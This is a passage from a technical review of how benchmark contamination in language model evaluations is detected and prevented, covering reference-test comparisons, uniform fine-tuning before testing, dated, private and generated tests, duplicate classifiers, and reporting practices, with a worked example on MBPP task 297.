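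In tests on deliberately contaminated models, the method detected 89% of cases with reworded questions and 98% with newly generated ones. Among public models, it estimated that Mistral 7B's score on GSM8K was inflated by 8 points. The estimates are relative to the other models, so the method misses contamination that all the models share. A poorly matched reference test can also cause a false alarm. When the reference was MathQA, the GSM8K score of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, appeared inflated by 36 points, probably because MathQA's format did not let the model reason before answering.

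Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed these results for 47 public models. Rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination raises scores without changing the order much.

A later experiment weakens that comparison. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned four models on the published wording of 100 GSM8K questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on unseen paraphrases. Comparing original and reworded questions would show only the 6-point difference and miss about 76% of the effect (95% interval 50% to 113%). Model rankings on the two versions can therefore agree because contamination has inflated both sets of scores.

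Xiao and Cheng's comparison with newly generated questions is better evidence, and it still found a correlation of 0.972. Unlike the reworded questions, the new ones also exposed models that had trained on paraphrases of the test. But if training on a benchmark improves a model on every question of that type, its scores on new questions of the same type will be inflated too.

### Giving every model the same preparation

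Some models do better on a benchmark because their developers trained them on similar tasks, even if the training data didn't include the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) adjusts for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before testing it.

They applied the method to 56 base models that had not yet been fine-tuned. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU, or 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point.

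This may be because the newer models were more familiar with the task, or because the fine-tuning taught the older models an ability that the newer ones already had. For MMLU, another experiment supports the first explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no lead when the researchers compared the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the same questions were presented as multiple choice. This suggests the newer models were mostly better at the format. For GSM8K, the fine-tuning used 600,000 worked problems, which could plausibly have taught the older models some mathematics.

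Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, and found that the rankings were then much more consistent across benchmarks. Current benchmarks give developers no stable best strategy. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, preparing all the models with this approach creates one, and that the resulting ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

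But the results depend on the fine-tuning data. Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% with the choice of dataset. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question, then answers each of the benchmark's other questions repeatedly and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. This training uses the test questions but not their answers. Models did about equally well on questions left out of the training.

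Wang and Heckel applied it to a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions had led the base model by an average of 27 points. That lead almost disappeared, although one version trained on the outputs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage. Here too, the extra training may have taught the base model something.

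Both methods measure what a model can do after some preparation. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs as released still needs the unadjusted score. Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights or a developer's fine-tuning service.

### Dated, private and generated tests

An evaluator can also prevent overlap by writing questions after a model's training data ends. This rules out copies if the developer states the cut-off date correctly and later training stages add nothing newer. The method takes a lot of work to maintain because each new model needs new questions. Xiao and Cheng examined 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and for nine of the benchmarks, no model's training ended before the benchmark came out.

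A recent question can still have an old solution. Someone could write an exercise today that asks for the run of days with the highest total profit for a shop, counting losses as negative. No training set would contain its text, but Kadane's algorithm solves it, just as it solves the MBPP exercise on binary strings.

The effect also shows up in scores. Olmo 3 gained about 20 points on MuSR mysteries that were absent from its fine-tuning data, and a recent date can guarantee only that a test is absent from the training data. Wang and Heckel's tests included the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and the 2025 competition took place after the release of the base models they used. On AIME too, most of the fine-tuned models' lead disappeared after the adjustment, which suggests that familiarity with a type of problem can still raise scores on a recent test.

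Evaluators can instead keep the test questions secret, as with GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K. Opoku and Banahene report that some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored almost the same on both. Outsiders can't check secret questions for errors, and testing a model through its developer's servers means sending the questions to the developer.

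A test leak may be hard to detect later. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector that uses a model's internal activations. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the detector scored 54 for texts the model had seen once and 52 for texts it had seen twice. The paper advises benchmark makers to prepare for leaks by adding a canary, a unique string that makes copies easy to find, and by withholding a random share of the questions.

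Because the split is random, the public and withheld questions should be equally difficult, so a higher score on the public ones suggests that the model saw them in training. With 500 questions in each group and a score of about 70%, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly 6 points. A more serious problem is that seeing the public questions can also raise the score on the withheld ones. Olmo 3 did about equally well on both halves of MuSR after training on exact copies of one half, so comparing the two scores would not have revealed the contamination.

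Generated tests use a template or program to make new questions. These questions take little work to produce, and the program can often supply the correct answers. MuSR's mysteries come from a program that turns a tree of facts into a story, so the 20-point gain also shows the weakness of this method. A model that learns how the program builds its mysteries has an advantage on all of them. *AlgoBench* partly avoids this problem by accepting a new variant only if the old solution fails on it.

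### Classifiers and expert reviewers

A classifier trained on labelled pairs can read both texts together and decide whether they are duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues used one for MBPP and one for CodeForces in their search, each trained on about 13,000 pairs. In testing, the MBPP classifier, which has 30 billion parameters, missed 11% of the duplicates, and the CodeForces classifier, which has 20 billion, missed 16%.

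The classifiers were trained on labels from Gemini, so they can also learn its mistakes. Gemini missed 30% of the CodeForces problems that were special cases of a training problem, so a classifier that recognises 84% of the ones Gemini caught finds only about 58% of all such problems. Each classifier was also trained for a single benchmark and may have a different error rate on another. Spiesberger and colleagues describe their classifiers as a first step and recommend that someone release a general one to replace similarity cut-offs.

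Expert review is the usual standard for checking other methods, but it doesn't scale. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. At one minute per pair, reading the 100 nearest training items for each question in a 500-question test would take about 830 hours. Reviewers also need to see the right source, as Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism study showed. Experts are therefore most useful for estimating an automatic method's error rate and settling difficult cases.

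### Combining the methods on one test item

Task 297 in MBPP is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, [3, 4]], 5] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate of it in Dolmino, a collection of about 100 billion tokens used late in Olmo 3's pretraining. The retrieval and judging steps below follow their search. The retraining results are invented, because nobody has run that step for this task.

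1. Retrieve candidates. The Dolmino item is a documented piece of code, so the evaluator embeds the test's description and its solution separately and lists the 100 training items closest to each.
2. Judge equivalence. The benchmark's solution keeps a list of unfinished pieces, whereas the training function calls itself on each inner list. A judge that compares the tasks should accept the pair, since both functions flatten lists of any depth. The evaluator can confirm this by running the training function on the benchmark's own checks.
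3. Retrain without the match. The evaluator returns to the version of Olmo 3 from before the Dolmino stage and repeats that stage five times with the full data and five times without any confirmed duplicates of the task. Random texts of the same length replace the duplicates. Each model then attempts the task 20 times.

Suppose the models trained on all the data succeed in 80% of attempts on average, and the others in 55%. If success rates within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 6 points. The 25-point gap would then be good evidence that the duplicates helped. If there were no gap, the model might have learned to flatten lists elsewhere, or the search might have missed other duplicates.

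Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so ten runs of a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would need about 4 × 10²² operations. At 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 29,000 hours on one H100. A better design would remove the duplicates of a random half of MBPP's tasks at once and compare the change in score on the two halves. Fine-tuning experiments, like the one in which Zheng and colleagues removed overlapping tools, need much less compute, but they don't show what the model learned in pretraining.

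### How the methods compare

| Method | Overlap it detects or prevents | Access needed | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search with an LLM judge | Reworded items and some with the same solution | Training data | Misses duplicates that rank low |
| ConTAM | Shared text that goes with higher scores | Training data and results for each question | Can mistake easy questions for contaminated ones |
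| *ConStat* | Gains that don't carry over to a reference test | Model's answers and other models for comparison | Misses gains that do carry over |
| Same fine-tuning for all models | Unequal familiarity with the task | Ability to fine-tune each model | May teach the ability being tested |
| Dated tests | Prevent copies | Correct training cut-off | Old methods and formats remain |
| Private tests | Prevent copies while secret | New questions | Same as dated tests, and leaks are hard to detect |
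| Generated tests | Prevent copies of individual items | Generator and answer checker | Learning the template helps on every item |
| Duplicate classifier | Same task or solution | Training data and labelled pairs | Missed 11% and 16% of duplicates in testing |
| Expert review | Overlap that a reader can recognise | Pairs to read | Slow, and depends on finding the source |
| Retraining without matches | Effect of the removed items | Training data, model and computing power | Remaining duplicates can hide the effect |

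### What to report

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends recording what counts as contamination, how the detector was calibrated, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the model's training cut-off. A paper that uses embedding distance to claim that a test is new should also report the following:

- The embedder and its version.
- The text embedded from each side, including whether it contained answers and whether anything was cut off. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) does this well. It compares the full instructions of its training tasks with complete problem statements or user requests from the benchmarks, and states that it left out reference answers and scoring criteria.
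- The cut-off, with error rates measured on labelled pairs from the same kind of data. These pairs should include some from below the cut-off. Even if reviewers find no duplicates in a random sample of 300 such pairs, the true rate could be as high as 1%.
- The size of the corpus and the share of it searched. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* gives both sides of its comparison, 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items. For a large corpus, the nearest-neighbour similarity of items known to be new gives a useful baseline.
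- A check of whether the overlap affects scores, such as retraining without the matches or adding a control benchmark, with the number of training runs. This matters even when every similarity is low, as it was for the web documents that raised scores in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*.
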